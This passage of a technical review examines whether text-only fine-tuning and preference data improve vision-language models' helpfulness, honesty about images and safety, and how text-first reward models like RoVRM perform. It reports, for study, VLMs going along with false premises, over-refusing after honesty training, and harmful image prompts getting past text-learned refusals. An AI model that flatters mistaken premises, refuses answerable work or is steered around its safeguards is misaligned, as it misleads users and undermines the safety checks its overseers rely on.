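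All three mixtures did worse than the original data on all five image benchmarks. Scores fell from 18.4 to 16.8 on WildVision, by about 3 points on MM-Vet, and by 1.0 to 2.1 points on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images. Zhao and colleagues concluded that better alignment on text does not directly carry over to images, and that improving answers about images requires good image data.

The evidence that the text data did harm is weak. The team reports no repeated runs or error bars. All fifteen comparisons point the same way, but they share a single baseline run, and if that run was unusually good, every alternative would look worse. *WildVision* has 500 prompts, according to *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), so the fall of 1.6 points is eight prompts. If the two models had different results on 40 prompts, with 24 going against the new data and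 16 in its favour, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The drop on MM-Vet is larger and harder to dismiss, but it also depends on one baseline run.

Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest that such scores can vary considerably. They list InternLM2.5-7B at 27.06 on ArenaHard in one comparison and 19.1 in another, both apparently against GPT-4. That 8-point difference is larger than any of the drops in image scores, although it comes from a text benchmark.

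WildVision also measures more than helpfulness. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* filtered it to test only general abilities. An annotator removed prompts that needed special skills, such as reading text in the image, which left only 199 of the 500. A model could learn to give clearer, more complete answers and still lose on WildVision because it had become slightly worse at reading signs and documents.

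The evidence against a large benefit is stronger. The AlpacaEval-V2 score rose 43 points, with no measurable gain on any image benchmark. Noise could hide an improvement of a point or two on WildVision, but probably not one of ten points.

One possible reason is that a VLM can tell whether a prompt contains an image. In this experiment, the text examples had long, careful answers, while the other 738,000 examples had mostly short ones. The model could reduce its loss on both by learning one style for prompts with images and another for prompts without, and nothing in the loss encouraged it to use the better style for both. If so, the text data might improve answers about images more once the model is no longer training on the image data, for example in a separate later stage. The experiment doesn't test this.

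It also does not test preference pairs, which include a worse answer as well as a better one. If both answers are long and fluent but only one follows the instruction, the pair teaches instruction following more specifically than a single good answer to imitate would. Text-only pairs might therefore transfer better than SFT examples, or worse if the difference they teach doesn't apply to questions about images. Text also made up only 5% to 10% of the examples, and the team tried this on a single 7B language model.

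### Gains on images from mostly text instructions

Tu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *MLAN*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about text data. In the first version of their work, they connected a vision encoder to Llama 2 7B, trained only the projector on image captions, and then fine-tuned the model on text-only questions and answers. They chose text tasks that resemble image tasks. For instance, finding an answer in a paragraph is similar to finding one in a photograph, because both require the model to find the relevant part of its input and reply briefly.

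They compared this with three mixtures that included images. GQA and RealWorldQA contain questions about real scenes, AI2D has questions about science diagrams, and POPE has questions about whether a named object is present. The POPE column shows F1, which combines precision and recall, and the other columns show accuracy.

| Fine-tuning data for Llama 2 | Average on four text benchmarks | GQA | RealWorldQA | AI2D | POPE | Average on images |
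|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 23.5 | 32.0 | 24.8 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| Text only | 74.4 | 33.8 | 41.8 | 52.7 | 69.6 | 49.5 |
| About 12.5% with images | 74.3 | 42.5 | 45.0 | 54.7 | 82.8 | 56.2 |
| 75% with images (Cambrian-1 recipe) | 72.2 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 54.8 | 77.5 | 56.2 |
| 94% with images (LLaVA recipe) | 70.1 | 44.6 | 48.6 | 48.5 | 77.7 | 54.9 |

Text-only training raised the average score on the image benchmarks by 12.8 points, but the gain varied widely between them. The AI2D score more than doubled, passing that of the recipe that used images in 94% of its examples. On POPE, a model that answers "yes" to every question scores 66.7, because the named object is present in half of the cases. The untrained model scored exactly that, and text-only training added only 2.9 points. When about one in eight training examples included an image, the POPE score rose to 82.8.

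This fits the split between the text term and the image gain. Diagram questions depend heavily on school science and on choosing an option in the right format, both of which a model can learn from text, whereas checking whether a photograph contains a chair requires the image. Tu and colleagues cite a finding by the Cambrian-1 team that models lose only about 5% on AI2D and RealWorldQA when they can't see the image. Much of the improvement on those two benchmarks may therefore come from better use of the question.

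Training on text-only data also takes less compute. The encoder in this study, CLIP-ViT-L/14 at a resolution of 336 pixels, splits each image into 24 × 24 patches, which adds 576 tokens per image. Text-only training used 78% fewer tokens than the LLaVA recipe and 74% fewer than the Cambrian-1 recipe, and ran about four times as fast. The mixture with 12.5% image examples matched or beat both recipes on the image average and ran about 2.6 to 3.1 times as fast.

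The current version of *MLAN* uses newer language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and recommends a mixture of 75% text and 25% image examples. Every run uses 186,000 examples, so more text means fewer images. On the 3B model, the 75% text mixture averaged 59.13 on image benchmarks, compared with 57.61 for training on image examples alone and 46.95 for text alone. On the 8B model, the gap between image-only and text-only training was smaller, 54.77 against 52.55, but it grew to 56.84 against 50.76 when the team used a different caption dataset for the earlier pretraining.

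Task variety also mattered. When Tu and colleagues dropped a quarter or more of the tasks but kept the number of examples fixed, the 3B model's image average fell from 59.13 to between 55.71 and 56.79, while its text average rose slightly, from 64.50 to as much as 66.35. A developer who tuned the mixture only on text benchmarks would have picked a narrower set of tasks and made the model worse on images.

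The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their conclusions:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Tu and colleagues, current version |
|---|---|---|
| Language model at the start | InternLM2.5-7B, already strong on open-ended prompts | Llama 3 models with no instruction tuning |
| Text-only share | 5% to 10% | 75% |
| Image examples | 738,000 in every run | 46,500 in the recommended mixture |
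| What the text replaced | older text | image examples |
| Image benchmarks | open-ended and closed-ended | closed-ended only |

The starting model is probably the most important difference. A base model has learned to continue text and often fails to answer in the requested form, so training on any instruction data, with or without images, helps it on every benchmark. In the first version, Llama 2 gained 12.8 points on images from text alone. The average gain over Llama 2 and Vicuna was 10.4, which implies about 8 for Vicuna, which could already follow instructions. InternLM2.5-7B could also do so from the start, and Zhao and colleagues' baseline included hundreds of thousands of image questions, so better text data had much less room to improve the model.

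Tu and colleagues tested multiple-choice, yes-or-no and short-answer questions. They did not judge whether longer answers were clear, complete or suited to the user, so the gains don't show that the model became more helpful in the sense used for preference data. They also did not test captioning or reading text in images, and reading text is one of the areas where Zhao and colleagues saw a decline. Like the Condor experiment, *MLAN* used SFT examples and no preference pairs.

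### Text-only pairs in DPO

Mixing text-only data into SFT is now common. Tu and colleagues collected the published shares of text-only examples in the SFT data of a number of VLMs. These range from 6% for LLaVA-1.5 to 100% for Kosmos-1, which had already been extensively pretrained. The share is about 14% for LLaVA-OneVision's single-image data, 22% for one stage of Eagle 2, 62% for mPLUG-Owl and about half for Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model that used roughly a million text-only examples. Many developers do not publish the figure. The spread suggests there is no agreed ratio. Tu and colleagues also note that studies of text data in fine-tuning often check its effect only on text.

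The clearest example in DPO is Phi-3.5-Vision, a 4.2-billion-parameter VLM that Microsoft released in 2024. Its DPO data was mostly text-only pairs, with some multimodal ones. Microsoft trained on image and text tasks together in both SFT and DPO to teach the model to reason about images while keeping as much of its language ability as possible. The text pairs were therefore meant at least partly to preserve language ability, and Microsoft did not claim that they improved answers about images.

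Microsoft published no comparison with and without the text-only pairs. Its closest test compared the model with and without safety training, which used text-only and multimodal data in both stages. Safety training raised the model's score from 4.66 to 9.10 out of 10 on VLGuard, a public safety benchmark with images, and from 3.56 to 5.44 on RTVLM, another such benchmark. The test can't separate the effects of the text and image data because it removed both together. Microsoft also reported that the model sometimes made claims its input did not support, and planned to add more DPO data aimed at hallucination.

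As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested this directly by training a current VLM with DPO on text-only pairs alone and comparing its helpfulness on images before and after. The closest test is the *mDPO* comparison described earlier, in which Wang and colleagues found that ordinary DPO did about as well on MMHal-Bench with the images removed from its training pairs.

That result is weak evidence for text-only data, because the method it matched, ordinary DPO with the images, had raised the score only slightly. Wang and colleagues also found that ordinary DPO did not improve with more data, which suggests that the images were contributing little in either run.

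Pairs with the image removed also differ from real text-only pairs because their annotators judged the answers with the image in view. The prompt may still ask what is on the desk, and the better answer still mentions a closed laptop and a mug. The model then learns to prefer specific claims about a picture it can't see, which could encourage hallucination. In a text-only dataset such as UltraFeedback, the question makes sense without an image, and the better answer is better for reasons that appear in the text. These text-only pairs might do less harm, but they might also help less because they contain no questions about pictures.

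Recent work on current models has most of the setup needed to test text-only preference data directly. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (October 2026) trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 39,369 image preference pairs, 30,000 of them about helpfulness and the rest about safety. It tested the results on open-ended image questions from WildVision-Bench and two versions of LLaVA-Bench, as well as on safety and MM-Vet. It compared them with the original models and six other training methods, including DPO, PPO and GRPO, but none of these baselines trained on text-only pairs. Another DPO run on the same number of text-only pairs would have shown how much of the gain in helpfulness depends on images.

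## Honesty learned from text, tested on images

A VLM can give a confident wrong answer about a photograph because it lacks the general knowledge the question requires, or because it claims to see something the photograph doesn't show. Text-only honesty data trains a model to admit the limits of its knowledge, but it is much less clear whether such data also trains the model to admit the limits of what it can see.

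### Two failures that look alike

Three questions about the earlier desk photograph, with its blurred clock and no mouse, call for an admission of some kind:

| Question | An honest answer | What the model must notice |
|---|---|---|
| "In what year did the first laptop go on sale?" | "I'm not sure, probably the early 1980s." | The limits of its own knowledge |
| "What time does the clock show?" | "The clock is too blurred to read." | The image lacks the detail |
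| "What colour is the mouse?" | "I can't see a mouse on the desk." | The image contradicts the question |

The photograph is irrelevant to the laptop question, so a model can learn the right behaviour from a text-only pair in which an honest "I'm not sure" is preferred to a confident wrong year.

The clock question is unanswerable because the photograph isn't sharp enough, and the mouse question falsely assumes that there is a mouse in the photograph. Neither problem can be detected from the wording, and with a different photograph, a direct answer to either question would be right. Text-only pairs can teach a model to write "I can't tell", but the model needs the image to know when to write it. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) similarly finds that unanswerable questions about images and about texts share some features but differ in many important ways.

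### What a text dataset labels as honest

UltraFeedback scores truthfulness and honesty separately. A truthful answer agrees with the instruction and with real-world knowledge, and does not contradict itself. Honesty concerns how well an answer's stated uncertainty matches the model's knowledge. To assess it, Cui and colleagues used instructions from TruthfulQA and FLAN because both include reference answers, which let GPT-4 compare how confident an answer sounded with whether it was right.

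Many of the honest answers came from prompting the answering models. One instruction was to use words such as "I guess" and "probably" on unfamiliar questions, and to say "I don't know" if necessary. Another was to give a confidence percentage at the end. A model trained on these answers could learn to be well calibrated or just learn to hedge.

For truthfulness, the dataset includes FalseQA's training questions, which have false premises. These are the closest text equivalent of the mouse question, but general knowledge is enough to reject them, as with a question about how many legs a snake walks on. A question about a mouse on a desk is reasonable in itself. Training on FalseQA might teach a model to challenge a question's assumptions, but it gives no practice at checking them against a picture.

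How a developer combines the scores also matters. Cui and colleagues averaged the aspect scores to train their reward model. Suppose a confident answer with the wrong year but a useful explanation gets 5 for instruction-following, 3 for truthfulness, 2 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, an average of 3.75. A bare "I don't know" might get 3, 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.5. The reward model would learn to prefer the less honest answer. A developer who wants honesty pairs should select them by the honesty score.

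### Questions that the image cannot answer

A large test of such questions comes from Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MoHoBench*. It has 12,158 unanswerable questions about 2,334 images, most of them everyday photographs. The questions fall into four types:

- Context dependent (3,122 questions): the answer needs information from outside the image, such as why a group of elephants has gathered by the water.
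- False premises (2,623): the question contradicts the image, for example by mentioning a blizzard in a scene without snow.
- Subjective or philosophical (3,983): the question asks for an opinion, for example whether the scene suggests that all living things are connected.
- Vague description (2,430): the question refers to something unclear, such as "the thing".

Another model, o3-mini, judged from a written caption whether each response refused to give a definite answer. It counted indirect refusals as well as direct ones. The final agreement between human and model judgments was 91.4%.

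The 28 VLMs refused 21.3% of the time on average. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision refused most often, at 55.3%, and QVQ-72B-Preview least often, at 7.4%, although the two are similar in size. Larger models refused only slightly more often than smaller ones. Despite its high refusal rate, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision scored lowest on both the quality of its reasons for refusing and its helpfulness.

The 21.3% probably understates how honest the models are on ordinary questions. Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models tried to answer it, so those five, all among the 28 tested, refused at most 40% of the retained questions on average in that round. Subjective questions also make up a third of the set, and most models refused them less than 5% of the time, but offering an opinion about the mood of a scene isn't obviously dishonest.

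The wording of a question is often enough to show that it is subjective, so text-only training could raise the benchmark score without improving how a model uses images. Phi-3.5-Vision, whose DPO data was mostly text-only pairs, refused 30.0% of all questions and more than 30% of the subjective ones. These refusal rates fit that explanation, but Phi-3.5-Vision differs from the other models in many other ways.

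Zhu and colleagues tested whether the image mattered by degrading 250 images and asking five models the same 1,000 questions as before. Random noise generally lowered refusal rates, although a worse image should make a model more cautious. They suggest that noise leaves enough visible patterns for a model to behave as if it understood the scene. With reduced contrast, some models refused slightly less often and others noticeably more often. Since only the images had changed, they concluded that honesty is not purely a matter of language. The experiment supports that conclusion but doesn't show how much of the 21.3% comes from language and how much from vision.

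They then trained three VLMs on 5,000 pairs that ranked a refusal above an attempted answer, mixed with 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V to prevent excessive refusal. DPO raised the refusal rate of InternVL2.5-8B from 13.1% to 96.9%, while its score on MMMU, an exam-style benchmark with images, fell only from 53.2 to 52.6. But every question in the honesty test was unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%.

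In another of their runs, DPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using only questions about everyday photographs, raised the refusal rate on a different image collection from 29.7% to 99.9%. The model's MMMU score fell from 50.9 to 17.0. It may have begun refusing exam questions it could previously answer, although a failed training run could also explain the drop. *Drawing the Line* (2024) describes a more balanced mixture for LLaVA-1.5. About 25% of its 11,000 instruction examples had "I don't know" as the answer, and about half of its 24,000 preference pairs involved questions labelled as known to the model.

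### Questions that assume something false about the image

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built the HalluScope benchmark to find out why models describe objects that aren't there. It has two subsets of 3,000 images, with four questions per image. For example, one photograph of a baseball game shows a bat but no cap. The first three questions are whether the image contains a bat, a statue and a baseball cap, and the fourth is what logo is on the batter's cap. Another language model judges whether the answer to the fourth question rejects the false premise.

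The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one subset:

| Model | Object is present | Unrelated object is absent | Plausible object is absent | Rejects the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |

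All five models usually recognise objects that are present and notice when an unrelated object is absent. They do worse when the absent object would fit the scene, and worse still when the question assumes it is there. LLaVA-1.5 correctly said that the plausible object was absent in 54.6% of cases, but rejected the false premise in only 6.3%. For many images, it probably had the visual evidence to reject the premise but went along with the question anyway. Training on text-only pairs in which the preferred response challenges a mistaken user might close some of that gap, but it is less likely to fix cases where the model also gets the direct question wrong.

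Counting shows a similar pattern. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models with prompts that overstate the number of objects in an image, such as a request to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three. Models often corrected the prompt when there were few objects, but increasingly repeated its number when there were more. Disabling a small set of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, reduced these errors by at least 40% with no extra training. Part of the failure is therefore a tendency to copy from the prompt, which language training might weaken.

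Khayatan and colleagues used image preference pairs to train models to resist false premises, in a method they call HalluVL-DPO. For each question, the answer the model wrote with a correct hint about which objects were present was preferred over the one it wrote with a misleading hint. The 20,000 training samples also included image descriptions and questions with true premises. Training changed only the language model. LLaVA-1.5's rate of rejecting false premises rose from 5.9% to 83.5%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 58.0% to 80.4%.

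If text-only pairs fall short here, it would be because they lack examples in which the same question deserves different answers for different pictures. The frozen vision encoder can't be the reason, because text-only pairs also change the language model.

Some of the gain came from the model becoming more likely to reject any premise, true or false. On CP-Bench, which also tests premises, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 0.5% to 71.2% on false-premise questions but fell from 100% to 75.5% on true-premise questions. The average of the two rose from 50.3% to 73.4%. A model that accepted or rejected every premise would average 50%, so LLaVA-1.5 did get better at telling true premises from false ones, but by less than the rise on false-premise questions suggests.

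### Refusing harmful requests

Refusing a harmful request also means declining to answer, and there is good evidence that this behaviour carries over from text to images. A VLM can comply with harmful requests even if its language model has had safety training, because adding images opens ways around that training. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tried to repair this with text alone, using a technique called unlearning. It lowers the probability of harmful answers, raises the probability of a refusal and keeps other answers close to the original model's:

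L = −0.5 · ℓ(harmful answer) + ℓ(refusal) + KL(π₀ ‖ π) on ordinary prompts

Here ℓ is the negative log-probability of an answer, and π₀ is again the model before training. The first two terms resemble a DPO pair in which the refusal is the preferred answer, but the method is not DPO and the result may not hold for preference pairs. Chakraborty and colleagues trained the language model and froze the vision encoder and projector.

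The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Three columns show the share of answers that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, one for text prompts and two for benchmarks of harmful requests with images.

| Training | Unsafe, text prompts | Unsafe, image benchmark 1 | Unsafe, image benchmark 2 | Accuracy on ordinary image questions | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% | 68.2% | n/a |
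| Unlearning, text only | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 68.5% | 2.2 |
| Unlearning, small image set | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% | 66.4% | 14.7 |
| SFT, more diverse image set | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 68.5% | 14.3 |

Text-only unlearning did at least as well as either method that used images, in about a sixth of the time. The small image set covered fewer kinds of harm, so the comparison does not show that images are useless. On the first image benchmark, SFT on the more diverse image set nearly matched text-only training. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that the range of harms the data covers matters more than whether it includes images.

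A follow-up, *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026), found the same transfer in three VLMs that connect images to the language model in different ways. After text-only unlearning, all three gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of harmful image prompts. Transfer from images to text was weaker. The protection was also shallow, because a more varied set of image prompts recovered up to 58–69% of the harmful behaviours that training had suppressed. Elsewhere the paper gives a rate of 19.2% before its proposed fix, so the size of the weakness is uncertain.

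Refusals learned from text likely transfer to requests with images because the wording of the request usually triggers them. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that whether a VLM refuses depends mainly on the text of the query. Nine of ten models refused less than 26% of the time when harmful images were paired with harmless questions. A harmful written request reaches the language model as the same words with or without an image, so those words can trigger a refusal learned from text. But the question "What colour is the mouse?" has the same wording whether the honest answer is "black" or "I can't see a mouse". The model has to compare the question with the image, which text-only pairs never require.

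Images still affect refusals to some extent. Adding a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%, while adding any image, even a blank one, raised the rate for Qwen3-VL-2B. Refusals also depend on the type of answer requested. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary image questions with requests to locate something in the image, using 15,401 matched harmful pairs. Across five VLMs, refusal rates were 31 to 59 points lower on average for the location requests, and safety instructions in the system prompt did not close the gap. Extra fine-tuning that included refusals of location requests raised the rates by 64 to 95 points in two models.

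### The experiment that is missing

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have trained a VLM only on text honesty pairs and then tested its honesty about images. The refusal results make some transfer plausible, but they don't show that a model would learn to recognise a blurred clock or a missing mouse.

A useful experiment would train three copies of one VLM, each on the same number of preference pairs. The first would train on text pairs selected by their honesty score, including some with false premises. The second would train on text pairs about helpfulness, to show how preference training in general affects refusals. The third would train on image honesty pairs, to show how much improvement is possible. Text questions with known answers would test whether the honesty training had worked on text.

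The test needs matched images for each question, such as a desk with a readable clock and the same desk with a blurred one. Suppose text-only training raises refusals from 20% to 60% for blurred clocks and from 5% to 45% for readable ones. Refusals on unanswerable questions have tripled, but the gap between blurred and readable clocks is still 15 points, so the model has become more hesitant without getting better at judging the image. For questions that falsely assume an object is in the image, the test should also include a direct question about whether the object is present, to separate failures to recognize its absence from failures to challenge the question.

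Borderline images need labels that allow for partial knowledge. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) describes a way to create such labels from disagreement between annotators. In one example, annotators read the word on a ramp as "kcm" or "kck", or saw no word at all, so the target answer was "I am not sure", followed by the possible readings. A model trained this way can suggest possible answers without claiming to know which is right.

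Researchers should also ask each question without the image, because a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports an exploratory check in which five models answered 4,751 image questions without the images. At least one model was right on 2,190 of them, or 46%. Guessing explains much of this. On yes-or-no questions, at least one model was right 86% of the time, and five models guessing independently would be expected to achieve 97%. On open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is much less likely, the figure was still 17.5%.

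## Training a reward model on text first and images later

Text-only preference pairs can improve a VLM's answers without changing the VLM itself, if they are used to train the reward model that scores those answers. A reward model trained only on text can't check an answer against a picture, so it then needs training on image preference pairs. Wang and colleagues trained RoVRM (Robust Visual Reward Model) on text first and then on images. The full paper came out in 2024 and a shorter version at AAAI 2025. Li and colleagues tried other ways to reuse text preferences, such as merging a text reward model's weights into a VLM or using the reward model to score written descriptions of images.

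### The three phases

RoVRM starts as LLaVA-1.5-7B, adapted to output a score instead of text, and trains in three phases:

| Phase | Prompt | Data | Learning rate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A text question | 20,000 samples chosen from UltraFeedback | 2e-5 | Learn general preferences |
| 2 | A question about an image, with a caption in place of the image | 10,000 caption-substituted samples | 1e-6 | Close the task gap |
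| 3 | The question with the image | About 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V | 1e-6 | Close the modality gap |

The text questions in phase one don't have to involve images. One example prompt asks for the next number after 2, 6, 14, 30 and 62, and the answer 126 is preferred over 6. A reward model that judges number puzzles well may still be poor at comparing two descriptions of a photograph. This difference between general text tasks and image questions is called the task gap.

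Wang and colleagues used preference pairs in which a caption replaces the image to close this gap. In their example, the prompt is a request for a detailed description, along with a caption about four mangosteens, one cut open. The better answer describes several mangosteens on a wooden table, while the worse one guesses that the fruit is a pitaya. GPT-4o-mini wrote the captions, except for images in the COCO collection, which already had human-written captions.

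The modality gap is the difference between reading a description and reading an image. Phase three uses the same kind of question and answers, but with the actual image instead of a description.

The mangosteen example also shows a weakness of captions. Its caption doesn't mention a wooden table, so the prompt doesn't support the better answer's claim about one. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to tolerate invented details. Phase three can correct this because the photograph shows the table.

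The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. It is 20 times higher in phase one than in the later phases, so LLaVA probably learns much of how to act as a judge from the text. The lower rate afterwards should help the model keep what it learned.

A text sample here is probably an instruction with several ranked answers. Wang and colleagues processed about 58,000 text samples when choosing their 20,000, which is close to UltraFeedback's 64,000 instructions and far below its 340,000 pairs. Their loss for k answers, ranked from best to worst, is

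L = −Σᵢ log [ exp r(x, yᵢ) / Σⱼ≥ᵢ exp r(x, yⱼ) ], for i = 1 … k

Each term measures how clearly answer i stands out from the answers ranked below it. For the four desk answers with scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.2 and −1.0, the terms are 0.49, 0.54, 0.37 and 0, so the loss is 1.40. With two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Choosing the text

Some text preferences may conflict with what makes a good answer about an image. Wang and colleagues therefore worked backwards, choosing the data for each phase by its similarity to the data for the next. They first chose the caption samples most similar to the image pairs, then the text samples most similar to those caption samples.

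For the text samples, the procedure is:

1. Briefly train a reward model on 5,000 samples, 2,000 from the text set and 3,000 from the caption set. This warm-up uses LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the reward loss for every sample, and multiply it by a random matrix R to shrink it to 8,192 numbers: g = ∇L(s; θ_warm) · R.
3. Measure the distance from each text sample to 5,000 representative caption samples and take the average.
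4. Keep the text samples with the smallest averages.

The gradient shows how a sample would change the reward model's weights, so two samples with similar gradients should teach it similar things. The average distance for text sample i is

cᵢ = (1/N) · Σⱼ OT(gᵢ, hⱼ), for j = 1 … N

where hⱼ is the gradient feature of caption sample j and N is 5,000. OT is the optimal transport distance, the lowest total cost of moving a pile of sand until it has the shape of another pile:

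OT(g, h) = min over γ of Σ C(z, z′) · γ(z, z′)

Here γ(z, z′) is the amount of sand moved from position z to position z′, and C is the cost of moving one unit that far.

Suppose each gradient feature has only three numbers, each giving the position of a small pile on a line. The three piles are the same size. All the values are invented.

| Sample | Gradient feature | Positions in order |
|---|---|---|
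| Caption 1 | (1, 3, 0) | 0, 1, 3 |
| Caption 2 | (3, 1, 3) | 1, 3, 3 |
| Text A | (3, 1, 1) | 1, 1, 3 |
| Text B | (0, 4, 2) | 0, 2, 4 |

On a line, the plan with the least total movement matches the piles in order, lowest with lowest, second lowest with second lowest, and so on. Text A is (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.33 from caption 1 and (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 0.67 from caption 2, an average of 0.50. Text B is 0.67 from caption 1 and 1.00 from caption 2, an average of 0.83, so the procedure would choose text A.

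Anyone who reimplements this should check the released code, because the paper leaves two points unclear. Wang and colleagues do not explain how a list of 8,192 numbers becomes a distribution, so the example above is one possible reading. They also define the distance as the sum of γ, which is the same for all samples if every pile has the same total mass, so the code presumably adds up the transport costs instead.

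The next table compares ways of choosing the text and caption data. The policy is LLaVA-1.5-7B throughout, and RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| Text and caption data | AMBER hallucination, best-of-8 | LLaVA-Bench, best-of-8 | AMBER hallucination, RL | LLaVA-Bench, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (images only) | 29.0% | 73.6 | 29.1% | 72.8 |
| Random choice | 26.9% | 77.2 | 24.3% | 74.2 |
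| Chosen by cosine similarity | 25.7% | 78.9 | 25.2% | 75.1 |
| Chosen by KL divergence | 26.4% | 75.4 | 28.5% | 72.2 |
| Chosen by ordinary (L2) distance | 27.9% | 76.6 | 26.0% | 74.3 |
| Chosen by optimal transport | 23.9% | 82.0 | 23.4% | 78.3 |
| All of it | 25.1% | 80.6 | 32.2% | 75.2 |

Randomly chosen data already gave a clear improvement over images alone. Optimal transport was the only method to beat random choice in all four columns, and the KL and L2 versions were often worse than random. The other methods used the same gradient features, so it is harder to attribute optimal transport's advantage to gradient matching in general.

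The selection took about 51 GPU-hours, based on the times Wang and colleagues list for the two phases. A team using best-of-8 sampling could skip it and train on all the data, but would score 1.4 points lower on LLaVA-Bench and spend longer on phase one. The selection matters more for reinforcement learning, where training on all the data gave a hallucination rate of 32.2%, which is worse than using no text at all.

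### Results compared with an image-only reward model

The right baseline for RoVRM is a reward model trained on the RLAIF-V image pairs alone, because a team could train that without any text data. This table gives the best-of-8 results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last column is the share of the total improvement that came from adding text.

| Benchmark | No reward model | Image-only reward model | Text-first reward model (RoVRM) | Share from text |
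|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER hallucination rate | 37.1% | 29.0% | 23.9% | 39% |
| MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | 55.0% | 47.9% | 40.6% | 51% |
| Object HalBench, answers with an absent object | 50.3% | 35.3% | 30.4% | 25% |
| LLaVA-Bench score | 66.7 | 73.6 | 82.0 | 55% |
| MM-Instruct win rate | 46.2% | 57.7% | 61.9% | 27% |

Wang and colleagues report that RoVRM lowers the hallucination rate by 13.2 points, from 37.1% to 23.9% on AMBER. The image-only reward model accounts for 8.1 of those points and training on text first for the other 5.1. Coverage also rose, from 50.3% to 50.8% with the image-only reward model and to 53.2% with RoVRM, so the model did not hallucinate less simply by mentioning fewer objects.

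With LLaVA-1.5-13B, text contributed a smaller share. It added 3.8 of the 14.4 points on AMBER and 5.8 of the 14.2 points on LLaVA-Bench.

GPT-4's grades may be biased towards RoVRM in some of these comparisons. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and also graded MMHal-Bench, LLaVA-Bench and MM-Instruct, so the text phase could partly have trained the reward model to match GPT-4's preferences. AMBER and Object HalBench don't depend on GPT-4's judgments, and RoVRM did better on those too.

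The comparison also does not control for the amount of training. RoVRM trained on 30,000 more samples than the image-only model, and Wang and colleagues ran no control with an equal amount of extra image training. They also do not give the image-only model's learning rate.

The comparisons had similar results with reinforcement learning and DPO. For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with PPO on 50,000 instructions. Their DPO variant, RoDPO, trains the policy on the text, caption and image data in turn.

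| Training of the policy | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 50.3% | 66.7 | 46.2% |
| RL, image-only reward model | 29.1% | 49.1% | 72.8 | 51.1% |
| RL, text-first reward model | 23.4% | 48.2% | 78.3 | 58.7% |
| DPO, images only | 22.2% | 49.6% | 80.9 | 56.1% |
| DPO, text first | 17.6% | 50.7% | 83.7 | 73.9% |

Coverage fell during reinforcement learning, so some of the drop in hallucination rate may come from the model saying less. On the 13B model, coverage fell from 50.6% to 47.7% with the text-first reward model and to 41.1% with the image-only one. Wang and colleagues also used the reward model to choose the final model, keeping the checkpoint with the highest reward score on 1,000 validation questions. A flaw in the scoring could therefore affect both training and that choice.

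Ordinary DPO on image pairs, which needs no reward model, did about as well as RoVRM with best-of-8. It was slightly better on AMBER (22.2% against 23.9%, where lower is better) and slightly worse on LLaVA-Bench (80.9 against 82.0), and it avoids generating eight answers per question. Training on text first improved DPO on every measure. The largest gain was 17.8 points on MM-Instruct, for the 7B model. The paper's introduction attributes this gain to the 13B model, but that model rose from 65.6% to 78.7%, a gain of 13.1 points.

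### What human judges preferred

Two evaluators compared answers obtained with the image-only reward model and with RoVRM, again using LLaVA-1.5-7B as the policy.

| Method and benchmark | RoVRM better | Image-only better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, LLaVA-Bench | 27 | 12 | 21 |
| Best-of-8, MM-Instruct | 33 | 23 | 43 |
| RL, LLaVA-Bench | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| RL, MM-Instruct | 44 | 23 | 32 |

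Across both benchmarks, the evaluators preferred RoVRM in 60 of the 95 best-of-8 comparisons that had a winner and in 69 of 107 such comparisons for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues report p-values of 0.013 and 0.0035, so differences this large would be unlikely if the two reward models were equally good. The individual rows are weaker evidence, since a split of 33 to 23 or 25 to 15 could easily arise by chance. Between a third and two fifths of all comparisons were ties, so the evaluators often noticed no improvement.

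The human evaluation supports the automatic results because it did not rely on GPT-4 as a judge. It does not show whether the judges preferred RoVRM's answers for their accuracy or their style.

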